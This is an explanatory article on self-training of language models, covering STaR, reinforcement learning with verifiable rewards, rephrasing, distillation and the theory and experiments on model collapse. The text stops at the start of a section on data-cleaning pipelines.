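# Barriers to large-scale self-training of language models: data cleaning, compute and fixed model size

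## What is a self-training run, and what are its stages?

A self-training run trains a language model on data from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Developers use these runs mainly to improve a model at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and to get more out of human text, which grows much more slowly than computing power.

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a token corresponds to around 0.8 English words. To write, the program draws a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A neural network computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, using adjustable numbers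 called parameters. Engineers fix the number of parameters when they build the network, and training changes only their values.

Training uses the same prediction task. The network receives existing text, and at each position an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that follows. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) therefore counts the training data of language models in tokens, the smallest unit that triggers an update.

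The training loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t),

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L, and lower is better for both. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text and estimated that, with their best settings for a single network, the loss would level off at 3.43 however large the network became. That is a perplexity of about 31, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 31 tokens.

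They measured this on held-out text, which the model had not seen in training. This precaution matters because the loss on held-out text began to rise again when they repeated the 200 million tokens too often. A self-training run needs the same precaution, because a falling loss on the model's own output is weak evidence that the model has improved at anything else.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines pre-training as the initial phase of training, on large general-purpose datasets, and post-training as the later refinement of the resulting base model through techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) or reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in the corpus. Post-training aims to teach it particular behaviours, such as following instructions or working through a problem in steps. Self-training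 can take place in either phase.

### The loop

In a typical run, the developers choose prompts, the model generates text, a check filters or scores the text, and training adjusts the model's parameters. The developers then evaluate the updated model on fresh problems and, if it is good enough, start another round with it.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used sums such as 478 + 256 to test what they believed to be the first technique by which a pretrained language model could improve itself repeatedly. The prompts are very easy to produce, since a short program can draw random pairs of numbers. The developers place a few worked examples before each sum so that the model continues in the same format.

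The model then writes out the addition column by column. In one attempt, it computes 8 + 6 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1; then computes 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1; then computes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and gets 734. In another, it drops the carry from the units column and gets 724. Attempts can differ because the program draws each token at random.

The answer key contains 734, so the filter keeps the attempt with that answer and discards the other. It compares only final answers, and nobody reads the working.

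The accepted attempt enters the training set as if a person had written it, with the sum as the prompt and the working and answer as the tokens to predict. Training makes each token of that working more probable, including the carry that the failed attempt left out. One example has little effect, but training on thousands of accepted attempts makes the network more likely to carry correctly in sums that were never in the training set. The evaluation has to check whether this has happened.

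Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. At the start it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round of training raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model that learned from 10,000 sums with answers but no working. The model trained with the loop had some help on problems it failed. Without this help, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Addition is a favourable case because the answer key is perfect and wrong working very rarely leads to a right answer.

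### Four forms of self-training

The loop has four main forms, and they differ most in how much enters from outside the model.

**Continued pretraining on free-running text** uses the least outside input. The model writes whole documents from a start marker or a few opening words, and developers then train it on those documents with the ordinary next-token objective. The openings are the only outside input unless the developers mix in human text, and no check removes bad documents.

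There is a mathematical reason to expect little from training a model on text drawn from its own probabilities p. Training on a text x pushes the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(x). When x is drawn from p, the average of ∇ log p(x) over all possible texts is exactly zero. A finite batch still moves the parameters, but only because some texts happened to come up more often than their probability warranted. These chance errors can add up over many generations and are one cause of model collapse, the loss of rare content and later of quality. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, give this risk as a reason for tying generated text to human sources.

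**Fine-tuning on accepted answers** breaks the balance, because the filter keeps only some texts. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the historical example. Its external inputs are a set of questions, their correct answers and about ten worked examples. The model wrote a rationale (its reasoning in words) and an answer for each question, and Zelikman and colleagues kept the rationales that led to the correct answer. In each round, they collected data with the latest model but trained the original model on that data, to avoid overfitting.

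"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" reports that its self-training loop eventually stalls because problems the model cannot solve contribute no training data. For those problems, the method puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asks the model for a rationale that leads to it, and deletes the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. The same model scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training to answer directly, without rationales. On grade-school word problems, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller in absolute terms, from 5.8% to 10.7%.

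STaR also needs a model that already performs above chance. GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. The filter admits poor reasoning when guessing often succeeds. With five options, about 20% of random answers are right. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up that replaced the answer key with agreement among several of the model's own answers, which left little outside input beyond the questions.

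**Reinforcement learning on scored rollouts** requires tasks and a scoring rule, for instance a program's unit tests or a proof checker. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Zelikman and colleagues showed how close STaR already comes to this. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the direction that raises the expected reward is the average of

1(answer correct) · ∇ log p(rationale, answer | question).

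The first factor is the filter, which sets the contribution of every failed attempt to zero. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) counts this as a weakness of STaR because incorrect solutions contain a good deal of information. Reinforcement learning can use some of it. A common method compares each rollout's score with the average for the same task, so that training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. It also generates new rollouts after each small update, whereas STaR builds a whole dataset before it trains. With this kind of automatic scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

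**Rewriting human documents** brings in the most outside information, since the facts come from the source text. The model rephrases the text or converts it to another format, such as questions and answers, and developers train on the varied versions. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rephrase documents, then trained the same model on the results. Accuracy on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the original documents for the same number of tokens.

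The method helped much less with anatomy questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Training on rephrased textbooks improved results by at most 3.0%, while looking up textbook passages at question time improved them by 12.6%. The books therefore contained useful knowledge, but training on paraphrases failed to transfer most of it. Kotha and colleagues suspect that the match between questions and documents matters, since QuALITY's questions were written specifically about its documents.

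### Self-training and distillation

In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the output of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The procedure can be the same as in self-training, with the teacher generating data, a filter selecting from it, and the student training on the selection. But the teacher's output contains knowledge and skill that the student lacks, and a gain may come entirely from these rather than from the procedure. A model that generates its own data doesn't have this source of improvement, so success with a stronger teacher doesn't show that the same procedure would work without one.

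Kotha and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work on rephrased web text, in which a 7-billion-parameter model had prepared the data for models of 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They therefore used one model as both generator and student, and then varied the generator. Data from a 70-billion-parameter generator improved the 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy by only 1.2% over data the student had generated itself. Self-training can therefore work on this task with little benefit from a stronger teacher. But if a better generator hardly produces better training data, a model that has improved in one round will add little in the next, and Kotha and colleagues draw this conclusion for rephrasing.

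Self-training can be hard to distinguish from distillation from a stronger teacher. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks of 300 million parameters, averaged their predictions, and distilled this ensemble into a single network the size of one member. The student retained 83% of the ensemble's advantage. This is distillation from a stronger teacher, even though the student was as large as any network in the ensemble. They were also surprised to find that distilling a single 300-million-parameter network into a new one of identical architecture lowered the loss, so some gains don't require a stronger teacher.

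Outside knowledge can also enter through the grader. Yu and Xiong pretrained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a small amount of human text and rewritten versions of it. The generators that rewrote the text started from a separate, already trained model, and one of the graders was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Yu and Xiong rewarded faithfulness to the source to keep the generator's own knowledge out. Still, the experiment is evidence about rewriting in general and is not self-training in the strict sense.

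### Why developers want such runs

The supply of human text is limited. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for the computing power used for pretraining. The standard estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. The estimate dates from June 2024, but Stanford HAI still cited these dates in 2026.

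The 300 trillion figure is an effective stock, meaning that it is adjusted for data quality and repetition. The indexed web holds around 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without significantly harming performance, and that training on the same data repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much. A quarter of 510 trillion, multiplied by three for repetition, is about 380 trillion, which is close to the published figure. The estimate is sensitive to both factors. An earlier version of the analysis projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024, and new findings on filtering and repetition moved that date by four years.

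Paying people to write more text is not a practical substitute. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year.

Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that generated text can replace human text in pretraining. Mixing real and synthetic data sometimes speeds up training by a factor of five to ten, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Yu and Xiong's results are more encouraging. Their rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as plain repetition, and at 1.1 and 2 billion parameters it outperformed an equal amount of fresh human text. However, these models are small, and every rewritten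 document was based on a human one.

A second motive for self-training is to improve models on hard tasks, and the evidence for this one is stronger. People publish many answers but few complete records of how they reached them, and paying experts to write out their reasoning is expensive. A model can generate as many of these records as needed, and in mathematics, programming and games a program can check the outcome. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data promising in these fields but left open whether it would also help with tasks that are harder to check. Stanford HAI likewise reports that synthetic data is effective in post-training, including for reasoning and reinforcement learning.

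Several barriers make it hard to go from a single successful round to self-training at scale. Generated text can degrade a model trained on it, verifiers accept some wrong answers, and contamination can pass through the filters. Generating and grading text also takes computing power. The network has a fixed capacity and may lose old abilities as it acquires new ones.

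## What happens when a model trains on its own text, with and without human text?

A model that trains only on its own unchecked output tends to lose variety with each round. The cause can be seen in a statistical model with only two parameters.

### Collapse in a normal distribution

A normal distribution, or Gaussian, has a mean μ, which sets its centre, and a variance σ², which sets its width. Suppose that a self-training run draws n numbers from the current distribution, fits a new distribution to them, discards the old one and repeats. The fit uses maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training as well: it picks the parameters that make the sample most probable. For a Gaussian, these are the sample average x̄ and the average squared distance from it,

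new variance = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This estimate is slightly too small on average. The squared distances from the true centre split into two parts:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n (x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The last term has an expected value of σ², because the average of n draws has a variance of σ²/n. This leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum in the fit, and division by n gives

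expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) σ².

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after T rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^T times the original. With n = 100, one round removes 1% of it, and 100 rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37%. A typical run keeps less, with half of all runs below about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average.

The mean also drifts, because each round shifts it by a random amount and nothing pulls it back. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. The model's distribution therefore narrows around a value set by chance.

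Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 under this correction if the sample size stays fixed. This happens because errors multiply from round to round. If one round halves the variance and the next raises it by half, 75% of the original variance is left, although the two percentage changes average out to zero.

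Rare values disappear first. If a value has probability q, a sample of n will miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, which is about 37% for a value expected once per sample. If the model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, a value that is missing once can never return, and the model eventually produces only one value. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. They call it late collapse when the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and usually has much less variance.

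They name three sources of error:

- **Finite samples.** A sample leaves things out by chance. This error disappears as the sample grows to infinity.
- **Limited models.** A model may be unable to represent the data at all, for instance when one Gaussian has to fit data with two separate peaks. On its own, this error arises only in the first generation, since the next model can represent its predecessor's output perfectly.
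- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may miss the best parameters even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

The Gaussian example contains only the first kind of error. Larger samples slow the loss of variance, but the expected variance stays above zero only if the sum of 1/n over all rounds is finite, where n is the sample size in each round. This requires the sample to grow somewhat faster than the number of rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which every fit also has a small systematic error. In that example, the estimate stays close to the truth if the sample grows slightly faster than the square of the round number, but not if it grows more slowly. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) likewise concludes that Gaussian and linear regression models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in the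 training set.

The sample size needed also depends on the model. For a broad class of statistical models, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) derives that the expected entropy, a measure of variety, falls each round by an amount proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. The derivation assumes many more samples than parameters. Language models often have more parameters than a self-training round has tokens, but they also start each round from their existing parameters and change them only a little. The result therefore explains why variety falls but can't predict how fast it falls in a language model.

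### Language models trained on their own text

The best-known experiment on language models, by Shumailov and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into 64-token blocks, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on these continuations. When later training sets contained none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in every round, the increase was minor.

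Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant text about architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, and also more text that it would hardly ever have produced.

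Two details limit what this experiment shows about larger systems. The generated text came from beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations. This removes rare content before training starts, so the experiment measures the combined effect of beam search and retraining. The model is also small, so it makes many errors in its first round that a stronger one would avoid.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, removed the second objection. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pretraining corpus is public. In each of three rounds, the current model generated one billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each document either with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a text from the pretraining corpus. The score is the average over six benchmarks of knowledge,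 common sense and reading comprehension.

| Model and human prefix | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average score fell in every row and every round. Without a prefix, perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to 11.8 for the 7B model and from 9.6 to 10.2 for the 13B model. Both models got worse, but "collapse" is a strong word for losses this small, since after three rounds they still worked about as well as before. Nakamura and colleagues give one score per setting and don't estimate the variation between runs, so a single difference of a few tenths means little. The consistent decline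 across six settings is much harder to attribute to chance.

They also tried to select better text. In one round, the 7B model generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third worked best and scored 59.9, the same as the base model. Filtering therefore undid the small benchmark loss but produced no gain, and perplexity on the original corpus was slightly worse than without the filter. Perplexity, unlike a check of the answer, doesn't measure whether a sentence is true.

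To test whether the training settings were at fault, Nakamura and colleagues trained the 7B model in the same way on one billion tokens from Dolmino, the corpus that OLMo-2's developers use for the second stage of pretraining. The average rose from 59.9 to 60.6 and perplexity fell, so the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters) was not too high for the model to improve. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 after training on Dolmino, compared with 64.5 after one round on self-generated text. In another control, the 7B model's average is listed as jumping to 66.3 after training on the original corpus, with a gain of almost 20 points on a single benchmark. That is implausible for one billion tokens of familiar text and is probably an error in the table.

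The cause of the decline is less certain. Diversity, measured as the average dissimilarity between documents, fell over the rounds in most settings but had no consistent relationship with the scores. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to the quality of the text. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compare generated and original documents as training data. For the 7B model without a prefix, GPT-4o chose the original in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. This is consistent with their explanation, but GPT-4o's choices do not establish how either kind of document affects a model trained on it.

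### A case in which unprompted text helped

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. Their models also wrote text from only a start marker, and no one filtered it for quality. After training on such text, Alibaba's half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of science questions, sentence completion, mathematics and programming. Training on an equal amount of ordinary human text from a public multilingual corpus did not produce the gains in mathematics and programming.

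Scores on science questions and sentence completion rose and then levelled off. On grade-school word problems, training on the most randomly sampled text raised scores sharply at first, but they fell back towards the starting level as training continued. Keeping such a gain requires testing the model during training and stopping before the scores fall, which relies on information that isn't in the training text.

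LLaMA-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, was trained with the same procedure and improved only on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and comprehension. Training on human text often raised those scores as much or more. The model didn't improve in mathematics under any condition, and it became substantially worse at programming.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Nakamura and colleagues used peak learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the 7B model and 9 × 10⁻⁵ for the 13B model. Alemohammad and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Qwen and LLaMA, which is 60 to 90 times lower. They also trained on only 5 million tokens, repeated 40 times for a total of 200 million, while each of Nakamura's rounds used one billion new tokens. They generated text only once, from the original model, so errors could not build up over successive generations of text.

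The gentler training may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because LLaMA was trained with the same learning rate and number of tokens as Qwen and gained much less. OLMo-2's decline also began in the first round, before repeated generation could have any effect.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied the learning rate for Pythia, an older family of open research models. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, the 6.9-billion-parameter version gained about 2.5 points on science questions and 1.5 on sentence completion. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, it hardly changed. The 1-billion-parameter version improved modestly at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it improved at first and then got worse. The best learning rate therefore depends on the model and is not always the lowest. The rate for OLMo-2 was at least six times higher than any of these.

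The model family also matters. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained less from training on text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B than on its own text. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from a later generation with a different training recipe, helped even less, and text from LLaMA often did harm. A LLaMA model gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so the effect is not due to Qwen's text being better in general. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-training can bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining but does not fully show, provided that the text suits the model. They cite a related reinforcement learning result in which even random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model but failed on LLaMA and OLMo. OLMo-2 may belong to the families that respond poorly to weak training signals.

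Their explanation remains a hypothesis. They ruled out some simpler ones, since text that resembled the word problems helped no more than text that did not, and two sets of text that were almost equally likely under the Qwen model had opposite effects on it. But they did not measure how the text changes the parameters, and "suits the model" has no definition yet that lets a developer predict the result. Training a model on its own samples initially produces no change on average, as the mathematics of free-running text implies. At a higher or lower sampling temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random), the average change is no longer zero, but it's unclear why it should favour mathematics in one model family and not in another. Separating the causes would require training OLMo-2 at the low learning rate and Qwen at the high one, which neither group did.

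Self-training moved both OLMo-2 and Pythia away from their pretraining text. OLMo-2's perplexity on its pretraining corpus rose. At the higher learning rate, Pythia-6.9B went from reciting about 540 pretraining passages word for word to about 34, and it gave lower probabilities to the true continuations. Alemohammad and colleagues count this as a benefit, since reciting training data can violate privacy and the benchmark scores did not get worse. But early collapse would look the same, because a benchmark average can rise while a model loses specific content that the benchmark doesn't test.

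### Replacing human text or adding to it

The experiments described so far discard the human text after the first round or use it only for short prompts. A developer who owns a corpus has no reason to do either. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement, where each new model trains only on the previous model's output, with accumulation, where each new model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

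They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a set of very simple children's stories. In every round, they trained a new model from scratch and used it to generate as much text as the original set contained. When the new text replaced the old, the loss on the original stories rose for every model size. When the new text was added to the old, the loss stayed level or fell. Adding text also made the data set larger, so they ran another test in which the replaced data grew to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which means that the original text helped by more than just increasing the amount of data.

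The reason is easiest to see for a Gaussian with known variance σ², where training only estimates the mean. The first model learns from n real data points, so its error has variance σ²/n. Under replacement, each further round adds an independent error with the same variance, so the total variance after k rounds is k · σ²/n, which grows without limit.

Under accumulation, the second model trains on n real numbers and n generated ones. The generated half is centred on the first model's estimate and adds a new random error, but this makes up only half of the data. It moves the average by half as much and contributes a quarter as much variance. In round i, the new batch is 1/i of the data and contributes 1/i² as much variance. The total is

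(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

which never exceeds 1.65 · σ²/n, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for linear regression. If the developers instead replace the data each time but let the generated set grow in proportion to the round number, the contributions are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the error grows without limit, although very slowly.

A model can still lose information under accumulation. In another experiment, with a model that generates images of faces, the error kept rising under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. The images still varied in major features, such as whether the face was a man's or a woman's, but details such as glasses disappeared. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data rather than human writing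 in particular. The stories were also simple, with fewer rare facts to lose than the web has.

### Why a small amount of synthetic data can still do harm

A result published a few months later seems to contradict this. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that even 1% of synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. They analyse linear regression, in which a model learns a rule that turns inputs into a number. A share p of the training examples follows a slightly wrong rule, which differs from the real one by a fixed amount δ. With plentiful data, the model learns the weighted average of both rules, and so it is wrong by pδ. Its squared error is

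p² · δ².

If the share p of synthetic examples stays the same, adding more data does not reduce this error, so beyond some point larger training sets no longer improve the model. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong collapse. Giving the synthetic examples less weight helps only to the extent that it brings their effective share close to zero.

The formula also shows that the damage can be tiny. When 1% of the training data is synthetic, the remaining squared error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the model learned from synthetic data alone. At 50% it is a quarter, and at 90% it is 81%. Even with 1% synthetic text, larger data sets eventually stop improving the model, but this does not mean that the model becomes useless.

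Dohmatob and colleagues also examined whether synthetic data harm larger models less. In their simplified version of a neural network, larger models were harmed more when the synthetic data were clearly different from the real data. Once a model had more adjustable parameters than training examples, this could reverse, with larger models harmed less, though still harmed. The researchers report that experiments with small language models support the theory.

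### One real data point per round

In a preprint later published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, Jangjoo and colleagues show that a single outside data point can prevent collapse, no matter how far the model's own data outnumber it. The result holds for exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson distribution and the coin toss. The main analysis also assumes that the quantities the model tracks have upper and lower limits.

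A simple example is a model of a coin, which consists of one number, the probability of heads. In each round, the model generates M tosses, and training sets the new probability to the share of heads among them. Without outside data, the probability changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. If it starts at 70%, the model ends up generating only heads in 70% of runs and only tails in the rest.

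Now suppose that each round also includes m tosses of the real coin. Whenever the model gets close to all heads, a real toss will sooner or later come up tails and move it back. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the distribution of the model's parameters θ in the long run. Without other safeguards it is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q, θ)),

where D measures how far the model with parameters θ is from the real distribution q. The number of generated tosses M does not appear in it. It affects only how quickly the model moves.

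For the coin, this gives a long-run average equal to the real probability r, with a variance of r(1 − r)/(2m + 1). With a fair coin and one real toss per round, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The model never gets stuck, but its estimate at any given moment is no guide to the real coin. Keeping the typical error to 5 percentage points would take about 50 real tosses per round. Preventing collapse in this sense therefore takes much less outside data than keeping the model accurate.

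The outside data must also contain some variety. If the developers recorded a single toss of heads and reused it each time, they would drive the model towards all heads. In one simulation by Jangjoo and colleagues, each data point consists of ten values, each like a coin toss, and the added data point had enough variety because it contained both possible values.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". According to the preprint, however, the effect depends on the model and the outside data. Developers can also do without outside data by building a preference for certain parameter values into the fit, which prevents collapse in some models but fails in the preprint's example with a Poisson distribution. King's College London mentions similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann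 machines, a simple type of neural network, and says that tests on larger networks are still to come.

### How the results fit together

The theoretical results look contradictory mainly because the papers define "collapse" differently. Shumailov and colleagues, like Jangjoo and colleagues, use it to mean that variety disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only if the error grows without limit over the rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues use it even if the error only stops falling as the data set grows. The coin with one real toss per round has collapsed by the last definition, since more generated tosses never make it more accurate, but not by the first, because it never gets stuck.

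The two analyses also make different assumptions about where the errors come from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the synthetic data are wrong only because the earlier models learned from a finite sample, so a larger original sample makes every later model better, too. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic data are wrong by a fixed amount, however much data there are. This assumption fits a generator with a lasting flaw, such as a tendency to repeat a common misconception. Real language models probably have errors of both kinds.

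The amount of real data added in each round also matters. Accumulation keeps the original data but adds no new real data, so the real share falls to 10% after nine rounds of generation. The error stays limited because old generated data remain in the set, so each new batch has less influence. Jangjoo and colleagues instead discard the old generated data and add outside data in every round. The Gaussian and the coin both collapse if old generated data are discarded and no outside data are added.

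Under all of these assumptions, the practical advice for developers is to keep the human text in the training set and add new human text where possible. The theory is much less helpful on how much synthetic text to add. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that the amount must be chosen carefully for a simple statistical language model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the highest safe share depends on the task.

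A small calculation shows why no single ratio can be right. Suppose a developer estimates a quantity from limited human data, with an error variance of v, and can also use unlimited data from a separate model whose error is independent and has a typical squared size of δ². A weight of p on the synthetic data gives an expected squared error of

(1 − p)² · v + p² · δ².

The best weight for synthetic text is v/(v + δ²). This is high when human data are scarce, because v is then large, and close to zero when human data are plentiful or the generator is poor. If both errors are the same size, an equal mixture has half the expected squared error of either source alone.

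This benefit disappears in pure self-training, because a generator that learned only from the same human data has the same error, and mixing its output with those data doesn't cancel any of it. The synthetic text has to add something else, such as knowledge from other documents, a check on the answers or a more useful presentation of the same facts.

### Rewriting at pretraining scale

Rewriting human documents supplies some of this, because the facts come from the source text. OLMo-2's 64-token prefixes tied the output much less closely to human writing, because everything after the prefix came from the model.

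*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, tested synthetic pretraining data on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These models scored 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points higher, respectively, than models trained on Nemotron-Synth, the strongest synthetic data set in the comparison. They improved on at least 12 of 14 benchmarks at each size. Because the comparison is between two synthetic data sets, it doesn't show on its own how much either adds to human text. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result.

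*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that a single round of training on rephrased text did not necessarily harm performance, and that most of the benefits of synthetic data came from mixing rephrased text with natural text. Model-written text in the style of a textbook often made results worse, even in mixtures with a large proportion of natural text. A ratio of synthetic to natural text that is safe for rephrased documents may therefore be harmful for text that the model composes more freely.

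Experiments that mix human and generated text have had varied results and give no general rule. Keeping 10% of the original text limited the damage to OPT-125M. In the experiments with children's stories, the loss did not rise even though the original text's share fell steadily as generated text accumulated. But with textbook-style documents, even a mostly natural mixture could do worse than natural text alone. The type of synthetic text and how it changes from round to round seem to matter at least as much as its share.

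*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* presents its findings as evidence against extending the theory of collapse to all synthetic data. This is fair for a single round, which is how developers of new models mostly use rewritten text. But the text for pretraining a new network must come from an existing model, so these runs are closer to distillation than to self-training. They don't show what would happen if the new model rewrote the corpus for its successor, and so on for many rounds. Going back to the human originals each time should keep factual errors from building up as they do in free-running text. If each model instead rewrote the previous model's version, any detail one model left out would be missing from all later versions.

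## How can a model's output be checked and cleaned before training?

One way to keep outside information in a self-training run is to return to the human originals in every round, and another is to check the generated text before training. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, explains why a run needs some outside source.

### Where new information can come from

Let W stand for the facts about the world, θ for the model's parameters and X for the text that the model generates. The model draws X using only θ and random numbers, so X depends on W only through θ. Under this condition,

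I(W; X) ≤ I(W; θ),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. However much text the model writes, the text contains no more information about the world than the parameters did. Training on X produces new parameters, and the same limit applies to them. If the parameters leave open which of two towns is older, a million generated local histories will not settle the question.

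The limit no longer holds once information about the world enters from another source. Prompts can supply it, for example when they contain news articles that were not in the training data. A verifier, which accepts or rejects each generated sample, can also supply it. Each verdict carries at most one bit, and less if one verdict is much more likely than the other. A perfect verifier supplies 0.72 bits per sample when 20% of the samples are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are.

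The inequality applies to information, regardless of how much computation is needed to use it. The rules of addition determine that 478 + 256 is 734, so the answer adds no information for anyone with the rules and unlimited time. Yet GPT-J became much better at addition by training on its own correct sums. A verifier can therefore contribute reliable computation as well as facts, and training can make knowledge already in the model's parameters easier to use.

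A model can store a fact in its parameters for some time before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they learned to give the answer. At some points in training, they scored well above chance on yes-or-no questions but almost never answered the open question correctly. More training on the same sentences usually closed this gap.

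### A cleaning pipeline

Developers usually run the cheap filters first, so that the expensive checks have less text to process.

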